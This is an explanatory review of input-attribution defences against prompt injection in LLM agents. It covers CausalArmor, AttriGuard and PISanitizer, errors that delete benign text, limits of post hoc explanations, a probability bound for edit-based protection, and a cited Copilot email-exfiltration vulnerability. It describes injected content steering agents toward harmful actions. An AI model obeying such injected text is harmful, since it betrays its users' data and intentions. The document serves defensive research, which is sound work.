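The comparison with input attribution is limited. In Hase and colleagues' experiment, tracing and editing were different operations: tracing restored a vector during one run, while editing changed the model's weights. A defender who scores an email by deleting it, and then deletes it, performs the same operation twice. Gradients and attention weights are computed without deleting anything, so the warning applies more strongly to them. The editing studies also mostly used short factual questions, which are quite unlike a long prompt containing an instruction.

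Both fields need test cases where the researcher knows the true location. *LACUNA* (2026) is a set of tests for removing knowledge from models. Before a model learns the knowledge, the tests fix where it will be stored. *LACUNA* argues that judging one localisation method by another would be circular, because it would measure only whether they agree. Planting an attack in a document avoids this circularity for inputs.

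### When harmless text gets the blame

Wrong attributions can also harm people when there is no attack. CausalArmor's default rule often flags an authorised action when a benign tool supplies a necessary detail, and PISanitizer sometimes deletes an instruction that the user wanted the agent to follow.

Unlike missed attacks, such errors usually just waste time or leave a task unfinished. But they can become safety failures if the deleted text was preventing harm. For example, if a guard removes the sentence about a patient's allergy from a doctor's email, an agent ordering medicine may choose a drug that is dangerous for the patient, even though no attacker was involved.

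To avoid this, a defender needs scores with the correct sign, because a text that discourages the harmful action should stay. Xie and Al-Moubayed's experiment suggests that complicated methods don't necessarily get the sign right. The weights of a simple linear classifier had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the measured effects inside GPT-2. SHAP and integrated gradients, which were identical for this classifier, had a correlation close to zero.

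Kim and colleagues raise a different concern, that an operator could use a selective guard to enforce restrictive policies that disadvantage certain users. They recommend transparency and oversight, because a user may not know that the system rewrote part of a document before the agent acted on it.

### Faults that nobody knows to look for

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations can expose a fault that the user doesn't suspect. They trained image classifiers to rely on a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background as a shortcut. The classifiers estimated bone age from hand X-rays, assessed knee X-rays or identified dog breeds. They counted a model as faulty if adding the shortcut to an image changed the model's answer to the class associated with it more than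 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

Gradient-based methods usually highlighted the tag when the researchers knew about it and looked at images containing it. None of the methods reliably revealed that a model depended on the blur.

The methods also highlighted the tag in sound models. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely each explanation resembled one that highlighted only the tag, with 1 meaning a perfect match. For plain gradients on the dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 in the faulty models and 0.76 in the sound ones, so the explanation would have made a sound model look at least as suspicious as a faulty one. Integrated gradients were hardly more useful, scoring 0.79 in the faulty models and 0.77 in the sound ones.

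They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When participants didn't know about the possible shortcuts, the median rating for a faulty model was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more doubtful but didn't lead them to reject the model. When participants did know, the median was still 3 with SmoothGrad, a gradient method. It fell to 2 only with a method that tests the model for concepts someone has named in advance.

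*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation do this. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. The explanations of a sound model and a faulty one may differ measurably, but someone who sees only the faulty model's explanations may not notice the difference.

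These experiments used image models whose faults came from training, so they don't directly show how well attribution finds a bad sentence in a prompt. An automatic guard also doesn't need a person to recognise the cause, though someone still has to decide which outputs or actions to score. A traceback tool that starts from a reported wrong answer can't help with one that nobody has noticed, and CausalArmor doesn't score actions that the operator hasn't listed as privileged.

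### What faithful scores would need to guarantee protection

Faithful scores could guarantee protection if they predicted the effect of the exact edit closely enough. Suppose they predict that the edit will lower the log-probability of a harmful output $Y$ by $D$, and the prediction is within $\xi$ of the true value. If $C$ is the original context and $C'$ is the edited one, then

$$P(Y \mid C') \le P(Y \mid C)\, e^{-(D - \xi)}$$

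If the output's original probability is 90%, the predicted fall in its log probability is 5 nats and the tolerance is 0.5 nats, then its probability after the edit is at most 1%.

Editing the input based on attribution scores protects people only if several conditions hold. The prediction of the edit's effect must account for all the deletions together and for any reasoning that stays in the context. The edit must match the one the scores were computed for, which is hard to ensure when another model rewrites the text. The target must include every output that would cause the harm, because ten equally dangerous commands with a 1% chance each could add up to a 10% risk. In a task with many steps, the risk must stay low at every step, because the agent might open the same malicious page again.

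The attribution would need to be faithful if the defender relied only on the predicted effects, for instance by deleting text until the predicted risk fell below 1% without running the edited prompt. An error in the prediction could then leave the true risk far higher than the defender believed.

Most defences don't need exact attribution scores. If a guard always deletes the top five passages, for example, the responsible text only has to be among them. A defender can also catch a bad attribution before it causes harm by running the edited prompt and checking the result. Wang and colleagues suggest deleting the text, testing the prompt and searching again, which works if the check detects the harmful output.

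### Evidence from real use

The failures described above come from experiments. He and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could let an attacker extract private information by email without the user clicking on anything. This shows that prompt injection threatens real products, but it isn't evidence about attribution errors. The CausalArmor and AttriGuard papers report results on benchmarks, which can't show how often a wrong attribution would harm users of a deployed system.

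AttriGuard is not provably robust, according to He and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues write that CausalArmor shouldn't be a standalone safety solution. Kim and colleagues recommend giving agents only the tools they need, asking users to confirm risky actions, monitoring the system and limiting how often an agent can act. They also recommend retesting the scoring and rewriting models regularly, because a change in how tools format their results could make either less reliable.

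Erasing the agent's reasoning can make a later failure harder to investigate, so they advise developers to keep suitable logs and control who can read them. To establish that a wrong attribution caused an incident, an investigator would need the original text, the scores, the edited text and the action that followed.
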